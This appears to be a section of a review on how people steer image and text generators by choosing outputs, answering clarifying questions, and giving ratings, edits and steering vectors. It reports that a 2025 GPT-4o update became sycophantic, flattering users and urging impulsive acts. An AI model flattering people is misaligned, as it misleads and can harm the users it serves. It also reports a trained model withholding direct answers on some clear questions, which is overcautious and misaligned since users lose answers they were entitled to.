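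Because of these limits, a larger search space requires more rounds. Setting all of StyleGAN2's latent numbers takes 2,213 bits, or more than 1,100 rounds of choosing among four pictures. Adjusting twelve photo settings with 20 possible values each takes only 52 bits. In each round of Koyama and colleagues' method, the user selects one of 3,721 points, which conveys up to 11.9 bits, so five rounds could in principle be enough.

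Jamieson and Nowak derived a limit for ranking a collection of known items by comparing pairs. They represent each item as a point in $d$ dimensions and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point. The answer to a comparison then shows on which side of the boundary halfway between the two items the ideal point lies. For a large number of items $n$, these boundaries divide the space into roughly $n^{2d}/(2^d\,d!)$ regions, each with its own ranking. Since an answer conveys at most one bit, finding the ranking takes at least about

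$$\log_2\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\,d!}$$

answers. For 1,000 pictures in ten dimensions, this is about 170.

The number of questions a person must answer depends heavily on how they are chosen. Earlier answers settle most comparisons, so in Jamieson and Nowak's method a person answers only the rest. On average, the number of questions grows in proportion to $d\log n$. If the pairs were chosen at random, a person would have to answer almost all of the 499,500 possible questions about 1,000 pictures.

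Alice only needs the program to find her ideal point accurately enough, so she doesn't have to rank every picture. If each of ten dimensions is divided into 20 intervals, finding the right interval in each takes 43 bits, so she must choose from at least 43 pairs or 22 sets of four pictures. *As you like it* (2018) shows that randomly generated comparisons can locate the point to within a distance $\epsilon$ if their number is proportional to $d/\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes about twice as many answers. With perfect questions and no mistakes, it would take only one more bit per dimension. Adapting the comparisons to earlier answers closes much of this gap.

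People do make mistakes, especially when two pictures are almost equally good. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, calculated how much this matters when a person's taste has a single smooth peak. Suppose the chance of a correct answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the difference between the two values of $f$. After $T$ comparisons, the expected shortfall from the peak is then, in the worst case, at least

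$$c\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}$$

for some constant $c$, however cleverly the program chooses its questions. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. Near a smooth peak, the shortfall grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance to the ideal takes 16 times as many. If people were equally reliable however similar the pictures were, the bound would fall exponentially with $T/d$ instead.

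Alice should therefore expect fast progress while the pictures are clearly different and slow progress once they all look nearly right.

### Four pictures, fifty times

Rajagopalan and colleagues designed MultiBO, which appeared in February 2026, for someone who has already used prompts to get as close as possible to the image they want. It uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, whose latent space has about 16,000 dimensions. That is far too many to search with a few dozen choices, so MultiBO searches a smaller space.

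The program starts from the best prompted picture and regenerates it while changing features in the network's self-attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to one another. During the first fifth of the denoising steps, it shifts, scales, rotates or bends these features as one would warp an image. The settings of this warp are the $x$ in the model of taste. Searching a 100-dimensional part of the latent space instead gave clearly worse matches.

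To make its four candidates, the program finds the setting with the highest expected improvement, $x_{\mathrm{EI}}$, and places points on the line between it and the current best setting, $\hat x$. It then moves each point off the line by a random amount $\delta_i$:

$$x_i=\hat x+\gamma_i\,(x_{\mathrm{EI}}-\hat x)+\delta_i,\qquad 0\le\gamma_i\le1.$$

The random movements are largest in the directions where the estimated taste changes fastest. This keeps the four pictures different from one another even when $x_{\mathrm{EI}}$ is close to $\hat x$.

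The user can pick more than one picture if several are equally good or each gets something different right. There are 15 ways to pick at least one picture out of four, so the limit rises from 2 bits to 3.9 bits a round. Fifty rounds could convey up to 195 bits.

In the experiments, a person chose a target picture and a similar starting picture, then steered toward the target for 50 rounds. Rajagopalan and colleagues measured the remaining difference with LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two pictures look. MultiBO reduced the difference to 0.55 with four pictures a round, compared with 0.68 for pairs. Showing six pictures barely helped, at 0.54, and showing ten raised the difference to 0.64. People apparently choose less reliably among ten pictures, although ten options can convey more information in theory.

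Thirty volunteers then looked at the final pictures from several methods and picked the two closest to each target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. These volunteers didn't steer anything, so their judgements show that the results were good, but not how easily an ordinary user could get them.

The five baselines were DiffusionDPO, IterComp, DNO, DAS and DEMON. In their usual forms, they make pictures that people in general tend to like, not pictures tailored to one person's target, so it is unsurprising that MultiBO matched the targets better. A fairer comparison used a version of DEMON that also let a person choose among pictures. This version had a win rate of 16% and stopped improving after about 30 rounds.

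Another comparison replaced the person with a program that had access to the target and chose the pictures with the lowest LPIPS difference from it. Surprisingly, its final LPIPS difference was 0.59, worse than the person's. Rajagopalan and colleagues think that people notice things such measures miss, and report that users moved their attention between the whole scene and small details. A person might also pick a picture that is a worse match overall because it has one promising feature, which could lead to a better match later.

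MultiBO still leaves much of the gap open. When Rajagopalan and colleagues gave the generator direct access to the target and pushed it towards the target at each step, the difference fell to 0.20. They give two reasons why MultiBO sometimes falls short. First, the person may face four pictures that are equally good or equally bad, so the choice provides little information, as the theory of unreliable comparisons predicts. Second, the warps allow only certain kinds of change, and some targets may need others.

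### Choosing compared with prompting

MultiBO's experiments don't show whether people would have done better by continuing to write prompts. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants, again by asking them to reproduce a picture that the model had generated. Everyone began with a prompt. One group then revised it. The others could no longer change their prompt, but in each of four rounds they could keep their current picture or switch to one of two variations. Choosing among three options conveys at most 1.58 bits, so the four rounds conveyed at most 6.3 bits.

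To make a variation, the program mixes the picture's starting noise $z$ with new noise $\epsilon$:

$$z'=\frac{(1-s)\,z+s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+s^2}}.$$

With $s=0.1$, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the picture should change only a little. With $s=1$, the noise is entirely new, which is like trying another seed. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise the same.

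Some participants saw random variations. For others, a learned policy set the size of the changes. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 60,000 simulated sessions, in which an artificial user always picked the picture closest to the goal according to DreamSim, the similarity program from their prompting benchmark. The policy tried ten values of $s$ in each round and gradually favoured those that led to the largest improvement by the end of the session. It had no access to the goal, so it learned only how large the changes should be, and the user still had to choose their direction.

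The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity. The scenes came from the captions used in the prompting benchmark, and the tile patterns were abstract designs that are hard to describe.

| Method | Scenes: last picture better | Scenes: average gain | Tiles: last picture better | Tiles: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
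| Revising the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
| Choosing random variations | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Choosing variations from the learned policy | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

Choosing with the learned policy gave at least twice the average gain of revising prompts, an advantage too large for sampling error to explain easily. The policy's own contribution is less certain. For scenes, the difference between 74% and 62% is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. For tiles, the difference is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points.

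The comparison also favours choosing in one respect. Someone who chooses variations can keep the current picture when both alternatives are worse, so a person who judged perfectly would never end up further from the goal. Someone who writes prompts gets a new picture every time and is scored on the last one, even if an earlier one was better. A fairer test would let prompt writers submit their best picture. On the other hand, people who chose variations saw only two new pictures a round and couldn't correct their prompt, which must have held them back.

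The model matters too. All three groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small and old model, because the experimenters needed to change its noise directly. In their earlier prompting benchmark, people using the eight models that accept a seed, most of them newer, raised the same similarity score by 0.056 between their first and fifth prompts, about as much as people gained by choosing on the old model. The targets and participants were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but choosing may have a smaller advantage with a model that follows prompts well.

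Another limitation is that DreamSim both guided the policy's training and scored the results. Human judges might have seen a smaller difference. As in the other reproduction tasks, participants could also see the goal, whereas Alice relies on a memory that may change after she has looked at dozens of similar streets.

### Where words do better

Words are far more efficient for a large change that is easy to name. Suppose Alice's picture has no bakery, and one variation in a thousand would put one on the corner. With four pictures a round, she would see a bakery about once every 250 rounds. Typing "add a bakery on the corner" would take her a few seconds. Similarly, one of the people breeding game levels complained that it was hard to aim for something like more enemies.

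Choosing can also trap people at a local optimum, meaning a picture that is better than everything similar to it but not the best one available. For example, Alice might have a picture with the right light and brickwork that shows the street from the wrong end. A variation that shows it from the other end will probably lose the light and brickwork, so she rejects it. Bayesian optimisation helps by showing some pictures from unexplored regions, but she still has to accept one that looks worse for now. With an image editor, she can ask in one sentence for the view from the other end and for the rest to stay the same.

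A person's taste may also change during the search. Koyama and colleagues' method treats taste as fixed, so choices Alice made before changing her mind would keep influencing what she sees. Interactive evolution adapts immediately because it uses only the latest favourites. Discarding earlier choices wastes information when someone has a fixed target, but it may help when someone is still working out what they want.

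Choosing among outputs works particularly well for pictures because people can compare four in a few seconds. Four drafts of 400 words each take nearly seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and picking one conveys at most 2 bits. A writer could use that time to explain what is wrong with a draft or to correct it. Four 30-second pieces of music take two minutes to play, and the listener has to compare them from memory. For text and music, choosing is therefore more practical when the passages are short, such as a headline or a melody of a few bars.

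Few people can use the most precise of these methods with the leading commercial models. MultiBO changes the inside of the network, and Vafa and colleagues' method changes its starting noise, but OpenAI's image interface doesn't let developers change either. A developer can still request ten pictures, pick the one closest to what they want, and send it back as a reference for the next ten. Each choice conveys up to 3.3 bits, and the developer can also change the prompt each round, but they can't set precisely how much the new pictures differ from the reference.

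## Can the system find out by asking?

So far, Alice has had to describe her street or pick it out from what the program shows her. The program could also work out which parts of her request are unclear and ask about them. She may never think to mention which end of the street she remembers it from, but she can answer at once if asked.

### What makes a question worth asking?

Suppose Alice asks for her street with a bakery on the corner. The bakery could be on the left or the right, and the time could be midday or dusk, so there are four possible readings. Entropy measures how uncertain the program is about the right reading $\theta$:

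$$H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

With four equally likely readings, this is 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average amount by which its answer $a$ reduces the entropy:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_a P(a)\,H(\theta\mid a).$$

"Is the bakery on the left?" splits the four readings into two pairs, so either answer reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. "Do you want the bakery on the left at dusk?" separates one reading from the other three. A yes leaves no uncertainty, but a no is three times as likely and leaves $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The expected gain is therefore $2-0.75\times1.58\approx0.81$ bits.

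These figures assume that Alice always answers correctly. If she misunderstood one question in ten, the first question would gain only 0.53 bits. Real requests also have far too many readings to list, so programs have to estimate the gain. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question, then picks the question that most reduces the spread of their answers.

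A more informative question can be less useful. Suppose the front door is equally likely to be green or blue, and Alice would lose 2 points out of 100 if the program chose the wrong colour. The program also assigns a 90% probability to its guess about which end of the street she wants to see the house from, but she would lose 40 points if that guess were wrong. Asking about the door provides 1 bit of information, while asking about the view provides only 0.47. But asking about the door prevents an average loss of $0.5\times2=1$ point, while asking about the view prevents an average loss of $0.1\times40=4$.

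Pranav M R and colleagues therefore define the value of a question by the result it leads to. If $U(y)$ is how much the user values the output $y$, the value is

$$V(q)=\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid a]\Big]-\max_y\mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

The first term is the best the program can expect to do after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect to do now. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with methods that only try to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions with simulated users, those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions when running on GPT-5.4-mini, and their answers were about as accurate.

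### Asking with pictures

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation (APE) asks users multiple-choice questions illustrated with pictures. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hiker who types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks her what the main visual element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails.

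The program stores her intent as a list of visual features and their values, such as "main element: mountain". At each step, a language model proposes features that the list doesn't yet cover and imagines several complete versions of the icon that fit the list so far. If the versions disagree about a feature, the program treats that feature as uncertain. For a feature $v$ with possible values $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and a current list $R$, the score is

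$$-\alpha_v\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(s_i\mid v,R)\log p(s_i\mid v,R),$$

which is the entropy of the user's answer multiplied by a weight $\alpha_v$ for how much the feature affects the result. APE asks about the feature with the highest score. It generates one picture for each option, using the same seed so that the pictures differ mainly in that feature. The user clicks one or chooses "Other" and types an answer.

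When the user asks for a full picture, a language model first writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then uses them to turn the list into a prompt. In one session, a 21-word request for a bedroom grew to 160 words over six pictures. The user can also edit the list directly, though such edits made up only 13% of what people did.

Wen and colleagues tested APE with 128 real users, who each came up with their own idea for a task such as a logo, a poster or a room. Half used APE and half revised prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. A questionnaire covered the three gaps in the gulf of envisioning and the system's overall support. APE users' total score was 19.8% higher, a difference of about 0.9 points per item on a seven-point scale. These ratings measure how well people felt the system helped them, and nobody independently judged the pictures.

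APE users generated 4.9 full pictures on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.1 for people who wrote prompts. But they also answered about 11 questions each, and every question came with several pictures, so they probably looked at more pictures in total. Even so, they didn't report a significantly higher workload.

The study doesn't show how much the scoring formula contributed, because the comparison group received no questions. Wen and colleagues tested this separately with simulated users on professional design tasks. Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, since average similarity to the target on DreamSim rose from 0.554 with the original prompt to 0.611 when a language model chose its own questions, and to 0.621 with APE.

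### Showing the user what the program assumes

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes image agents, built at Google DeepMind, that store their guesses about what the user wants in a "belief graph". The graph lists the things that might appear in the picture, their properties and their relationships, with a probability and an importance score for each. If the user requests a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, for example, the graph might show a 35% chance that they want a fork. The user can correct the graph directly or answer the agent's questions, and the agent then rewrites the prompt and rebuilds the graph.

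They compared three ways of choosing questions. One agent used a formula much like APE's, which multiplies importance by uncertainty. Another gave the graph to a language model and had it write the question. The third ignored the graph and gave a language model only the conversation and some general advice, such as to be concise.

The agent that ignored the graph did best on almost every automatic measure. On a set of 30 artistic images, similarity to the target was 0.54 without questions, 0.59 for the agent that used the formula, 0.64 for the language model that read the graph and 0.69 for the agent that ignored it. The formula sometimes produced pointless questions, such as whether to include a cake the user had already mentioned. The language model that read the graph relied too heavily on importance scores that could be wrong.

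However, simulated users answered all the questions. The best agent often asked several things at once, such as what a cake stood on and what colour and shape it was. A program with a full description of the target can answer such questions easily, but a person may find them tiresome.

Real people judged the finished pictures. They ranked an agent's picture first for content at least 78% of the time, but chance alone would give 75%, because three of the four pictures came from agents. On two of the three image collections, they ranked the graph-reading agent's pictures first for content more often than those of the agent that ignored the graph.

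Hahn and colleagues also showed mock-ups to 143 regular users of image generators, none of whom had tried the system. About 60% thought that clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and 53% thought the same of the graph of objects. The figure for questions rises to 91% if it includes people who said only that questions "could help".

### Training language models to ask

Developers often train language models to produce replies that people rate highly one at a time. A clarifying question can do badly under such a scheme because it doesn't complete any of the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out. Their program simulates several continuations, with another language model playing the user, and averages a score of the form

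$$R=\text{quality of the result}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{length},\,1)+\text{engagement}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more, and a language model rates engagement. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model removes punctuation and common words without being asked. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text split, which brings no immediate reward but leads to correct code later.

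The study also included 201 real people, who wrote a document with the trained model, the original model or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. The model that was only told to ask questions was the slowest, and one person complained that it kept asking the same ones.

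Training didn't fully teach the model when to ask. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%. Someone who mostly makes clear requests might find the original model less annoying.

Pranav M R and colleagues reward questions more directly. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide up to 15 details and turn the rest into an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, and is rewarded for the share of hidden details that it includes in its final prompt. With a patient simulated user, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, it recovered only about 14% both before and after training, so the gain came from better questions rather than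 better guesses.

The improvement was much smaller for the 76 real people in the study. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the trained assistant's questions raised the similarity between the picture and the photograph by an average of 0.016, and the untrained assistant's questions raised it by 0.009. Real people had already written long prompts, which left less for the assistant to find out. They also have to look at the photograph and put what they see into words, while a simulated user answers every question accurately from a written description.

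### How many questions will people answer?

The participants in that study typically answered three questions before each picture, although they could answer up to 15 and the researchers had offered a bonus for good performance. At least a quarter of the rounds ended after one answer or none. APE's users answered far more questions, but they mostly clicked on pictures instead of typing, and they could generate a full picture whenever they liked.

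The number of questions is a poor measure of effort. People answered 2.8 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions were each about 21 words longer, and the whole exchange came to 267 words instead of 195. Each round still took less time, 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, so the longer questions seem to have been worthwhile.

In simulations, Pranav M R and colleagues let assistants decide when to stop asking questions. The trained assistants usually stopped too early, and the share of hidden details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with impatient simulated users didn't make the assistants better at dealing with impatience.

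People don't seem to mind a few good questions. Participants who answered clarifying questions in *Is That Clear?* (2026) felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't rate the responses as significantly more useful. They also felt less need to double-check them. This is a risk if the questions missed something important, because a user may take a sensible question as a sign that the assistant has understood everything else.

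### Questions about things the user hasn't considered

Illustrated questions can help people who haven't yet formed a preference. One APE user had never thought about the lighting but had a definite preference after seeing the options. Others said the questions brought out details they had overlooked.

It is hard to tell whether the examples revealed a preference or created one. The person with the bedroom ended up with pastel murals and bold pop art, neither of which was in the original request. This doesn't matter if they only wanted an attractive bedroom, but Alice could get a charming detail that was never on her street.

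The options also favour common tastes, because a language model generates the likely ones. In the breakfast example, Hahn and colleagues suggest offering American, Indian, European and Chinese food. Someone who wants a Faroese breakfast has to type it. APE users chose "Other" for fewer than 5% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. Perhaps the options covered nearly everything they wanted, or clicking something close was easier than explaining what was missing. The second explanation would be another case of people accepting a default to save effort.

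APE users rated only 53% of its questions as useful, and some wished they could skip questions or go back. A "you decide" button would help with questions about details that don't matter to the user. It would also let users tell the program that they have no preference, which they can't do by picking one of the offered values.

### When is it better to guess?

Asking takes the user effort every time, whereas guessing takes effort only when the guess is wrong. Suppose answering a question takes Alice 10 seconds and settles the matter, while noticing and correcting a mistake takes her 30. If the program guesses correctly with probability $p$, guessing takes her $30(1-p)$ seconds on average, so the program should guess if $p$ is above two thirds and ask otherwise. If a mistake is hard to undo, such as an email to the wrong client, the program should ask even when it is fairly sure.

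Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program that makes this comparison. It generates several possible intents, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a guess, and chooses the option with the higher expected value after subtracting the user's effort. When simulated users could correct its answers, the program asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they tested. On cooking tasks where nobody could correct the result, it satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as a program that always asked, but asked only an eleventh as many questions.

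Ordinary reasoning models were worse at deciding when to ask. Above low reasoning effort, they asked very few questions, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one interpretation of the request. A stronger model may therefore need specific training or instructions to ask when it should.

Some recent designs combine a guess with a question. The writing assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) shows each question with the answer it expects, so the user can type "ok" or correct it. *CoWriter* (2026) instructs its assistant to make small changes immediately and mention any assumption in a phrase, but to leave decisions such as the direction of an argument to the user. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes rough drafts with comments that mark what the AI is unsure about. For a literature review, the user could star or delete papers in a draft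 list instead of answering questions about which ones matter.

The APE study comes closest to testing asking against guessing with real people, since the participants who wrote prompts saw a picture after each attempt and could then correct the prompt. These participants felt less well supported than those who answered questions. But the image generator made a new picture for every prompt, and guessing should work better with a current editor, which makes corrections easier. Alice could then let the program guess the colour of the front door, and answer questions only about things that would be tedious to change later, such as which end of the street she is looking from.

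## Can a system learn preferences from ratings, edits and past choices?

Alice's answers about her street help with only one picture. If she illustrates a family history next month, she may have to explain again that she likes muted colours. Choosing among pictures has the same drawback if the program doesn't save her choices when the session ends. A system that kept what it learned could use one explanation for many requests, though it might also apply an old preference where it doesn't belong.

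People regularly give evidence of their preferences by rating outputs, correcting them by hand and asking for revisions. Some of these kinds of feedback reveal much more than others.

### What a rating leaves out

A thumbs-up conveys at most one bit of information, so the company learns that an output pleased someone but not why. If Alice approves of a picture of a brick street at dusk, she may like the brick, the light or the bakery. A program can separate these explanations if she rates many pictures in which the three vary independently. It is much harder to separate reasons that usually occur together, such as liking a reply because it is right and liking it because it agrees with you.

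OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training made the model more likely to write the kinds of reply that scored well. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

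Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update, but began to withdraw it within days. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

That update pooled ratings from many people. A system that learned from Alice's ratings alone could have the same problem, and nobody else's ratings would counteract her weakness for flattery. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

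### A model of one person's taste

Ratings are more useful when one person rates hundreds of things. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) generated 5,077 artworks and photographs with two recent image models, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated an average of 365 pictures each on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Each picture received about 15 ratings, so the collection shows where people disagree.

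The researchers then trained a reward model, a program that predicts how much a given person will like a picture. Its inputs are the picture, the prompt, facts about the person such as age and gender, and a list of numbers learned separately for each person. That list captures preferences the other facts don't explain.

Someone new has no such list, so the program builds one from 15 rated pictures. If $v_i$ is a vector that describes picture $i$ and $r_i$ is the person's rating of it, the person's profile is

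$$p=\frac{\sum_i r_i v_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

an average in which the pictures they liked count for more. The program finds the five people in the training data with the most similar profiles and blends their lists. Newcomers therefore get a mixture of tastes the program already knows, which may fit badly if their own taste is unlike anyone's in the training data.

In 66.3% of cases, the model correctly predicted which of two pictures a person outside the training data had rated higher, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a reward model of general taste. Many of these pairs had almost equal ratings, and leaving them out raised the new model's accuracy to nearly 80%. But it did much worse on pairs that people disagreed about, where a model of general taste can do no better than chance. Its accuracy on those pairs was 61% for people in the training data and 55% for new people.

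Maerten and colleagues use the reward model in a loop to steer image generation. A language model writes 20 variations of the user's prompt, an image model renders each one, and the reward model scores the results for that user. The highest-scoring prompt becomes the starting point for the next round. The loop runs for at most five rounds, so it can generate up to 100 pictures without the user looking at any of them.

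Six people whose data had been used in training then compared pictures generated from 18 prompts, without knowing how each picture was made. The researchers converted 7,650 comparisons into scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts how often each side will win.

| Picture optimised for | Elo score | Expected wins against the original picture |
|---|---|---|
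| The viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nothing (the original picture) | 1016 | – |
| General taste, by HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| General quality, by Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Pictures optimised for the viewer did best, but those optimised for somebody else also beat the original. Of the 49 points gained, 22 came from changes that people seem to like in general. The remaining 27 correspond to a viewer who would prefer their own version to another participant's about 54% of the time. That is a small advantage given that viewers had already rated hundreds of pictures, and Maerten and colleagues don't report whether it is statistically significant.

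The generic reward models made pictures worse by pushing the prompts towards an oversaturated, artificial look. Optimising hard for a score can therefore be worse than not optimising at all.

Even a perfect model of Alice's taste would not include what her street looked like. The participants rated how attractive the pictures were, and Alice might like golden evening light even though her street was usually grey. The loop could then make her picture more pleasing but less accurate.

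### Learning from corrections

An edit is more informative than a rating because it shows what was wrong and what the person wanted instead. People also make edits for their own purposes, so they don't have to do extra work to teach the system.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a writing assistant that turns a user's edits into written descriptions of their preferences. When the user changes a draft, a language model compares the two versions and guesses a preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points". The program stores this guess with a numerical summary of the task. For the next task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines the preferences stored with them and adds the result to the prompt.

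The researchers measured effort by edit distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Over 200 tasks, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. An assistant that knew the true preferences from the start would have reduced it by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails.

The assistant had to remember which task each preference belonged to. The user in this test wanted playful stories from news articles but bullet points from encyclopedia entries. On summaries, an assistant that learned one preference for everything from the early edits had a total edit distance 35% higher than one that learned nothing. A wrong preference is worse than none because the assistant commits to it, whereas an assistant without one writes something more neutral.

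GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests, following preferences that the researchers had written. In a small additional test, three people edited 20 summaries according to the same preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. None of these tests shows how well the method would discover people's own preferences.

Real people may also stop editing before the text is what they want. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects learning in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of training signal: an example to copy, evidence that the edited text is better than the draft, and a penalty equal to the amount of editing.

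Training a model to copy users' edits works well only if people edit thoroughly. Suppose a user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning any given draft into the ideal text. Under some further assumptions about how people edit, Misra and colleagues prove that the distribution of edited texts is at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from the ideal as the distribution of drafts. A model that copied the edits perfectly would therefore close at least 90% of the gap if $\gamma=0.9$, but might close only 10% if $\gamma=0.1$. Even a half-finished edit can be good evidence that the new version is better than the old one.

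They tested this by training a small open model on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, and others only a random part of it. The table shows the remaining edit distance on new tasks, divided by draft length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
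|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying hardly improved the summaries when edits were partial. Training on both signals at once worked best for summaries but barely helped on emails with partial edits. The last method tries all three trained models on new tasks and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best method, but its largest gap from the best was slightly smaller than any other method's.

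One person would take years to produce 10,000 edits, so this kind of training suits a company or a profession better than an individual. Misra and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

An unedited draft also isn't necessarily what the user wanted. People may accept an AI's default because changing it is too much trouble, as Castro and colleagues' theory suggests. CIPHER treats few or no edits as confirmation that the preference it inferred was right, so a tired user who lets a mediocre email through would strengthen the preference that produced it.

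### A direction inside the model

Some preferences are hard to put into words, even for a language model given all the edits. A third approach avoids describing them and instead changes the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text. Researchers can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of one layer, much like moving a slider in a latent space.

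Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, obtain the vector from a person's past conversations. People often react to a first reply with requests like "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". For each conversation $s$, the program averages the activations over the first reply to get $h_{s,0}$, and over the last reply, after all the feedback, to get $h_{s,T}$. The user's direction is the average change over $S$ conversations,

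$$v=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_{s,T}-h_{s,0}\right),$$

and when the model answers a new question, the program replaces the activations $z$ of the chosen layer with

$$z'=z+\alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=0$, the model behaves as usual.

Averaging matters because most of the change in any one conversation concerns its topic. Suppose the recurring part of the change has length 1, while the part specific to each conversation has length 5 and points in a random direction. After 60 conversations, the recurring part of the average still has length 1, but the random part shrinks to about $5/\sqrt{60}\approx0.65$. The method depends on the person's preferences being consistent across conversations. If someone wants brief answers about cooking and long ones about law, the two changes may cancel out.

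Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations with Qwen3, an open model. Another language model, which had also read the profile, judged replies on ten new topics. With the best settings, steering raised the smaller Qwen3 model's Elo score from 1364 to 1605 and the larger one's from 1342 to 1592. With gains of that size, a steered reply would be expected to win about 80% of comparisons with an unsteered one.

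As with the pictures, much of the gain may not have come from learning the individual user's preferences. For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions taken from other users. The user's own direction did better at every setting, by 32 to 72 points with the smaller model and 37 to 105 with the larger. If these scores are comparable with the earlier ones, another user's direction would have produced more than half of the improvement. Perhaps most of the simulated users asked for similar changes, such as more concrete advice.

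The direction still mattered. Replies steered along a user's direction beat replies steered the opposite way by about 240 and 282 points at the best settings, so adding an arbitrary vector of the right size would not have been enough.

No real user took part in this test. The LinkedIn profiles describe careers and contain no stated preferences about replies, so both the simulated user and the judge had to guess what someone with that career would like. The result shows that the vector can carry a consistent preference from old conversations to new topics, but it is weak evidence that the profiles' owners would prefer the replies.

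### What happens when the steering gets stronger

In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the smaller model had to remember a preference through a long stretch of unrelated conversation. Steering with $\alpha=0.05$ raised the share of replies that respected the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%, but increasing $\alpha$ to 0.07 brought no further improvement (76.1%).

Much stronger steering can damage everything else. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, tried to make an older chat model, Llama 2, less toxic and more helpful. Their standard method measures how far the activations $h$ point along a concept's direction $s$, and subtracts $\beta$ times that amount:

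$$h'=h-\beta\,\langle h,s\rangle\,s.$$

With $\beta=1$ this removes the concept, and with $\beta=2$ it reverses the concept. The researchers also asked the steered model for unrelated things, such as mathematics and sarcasm, and had another language model score how well it handled them from 0 to 10. The score was 8.46 without steering and 8.45 with $\beta=3$, but fell to 3.11 with $\beta=5$. By then the model had also become less helpful and no less toxic. A user who increased $\beta$ gradually might see no harm until the replies suddenly got much worse.

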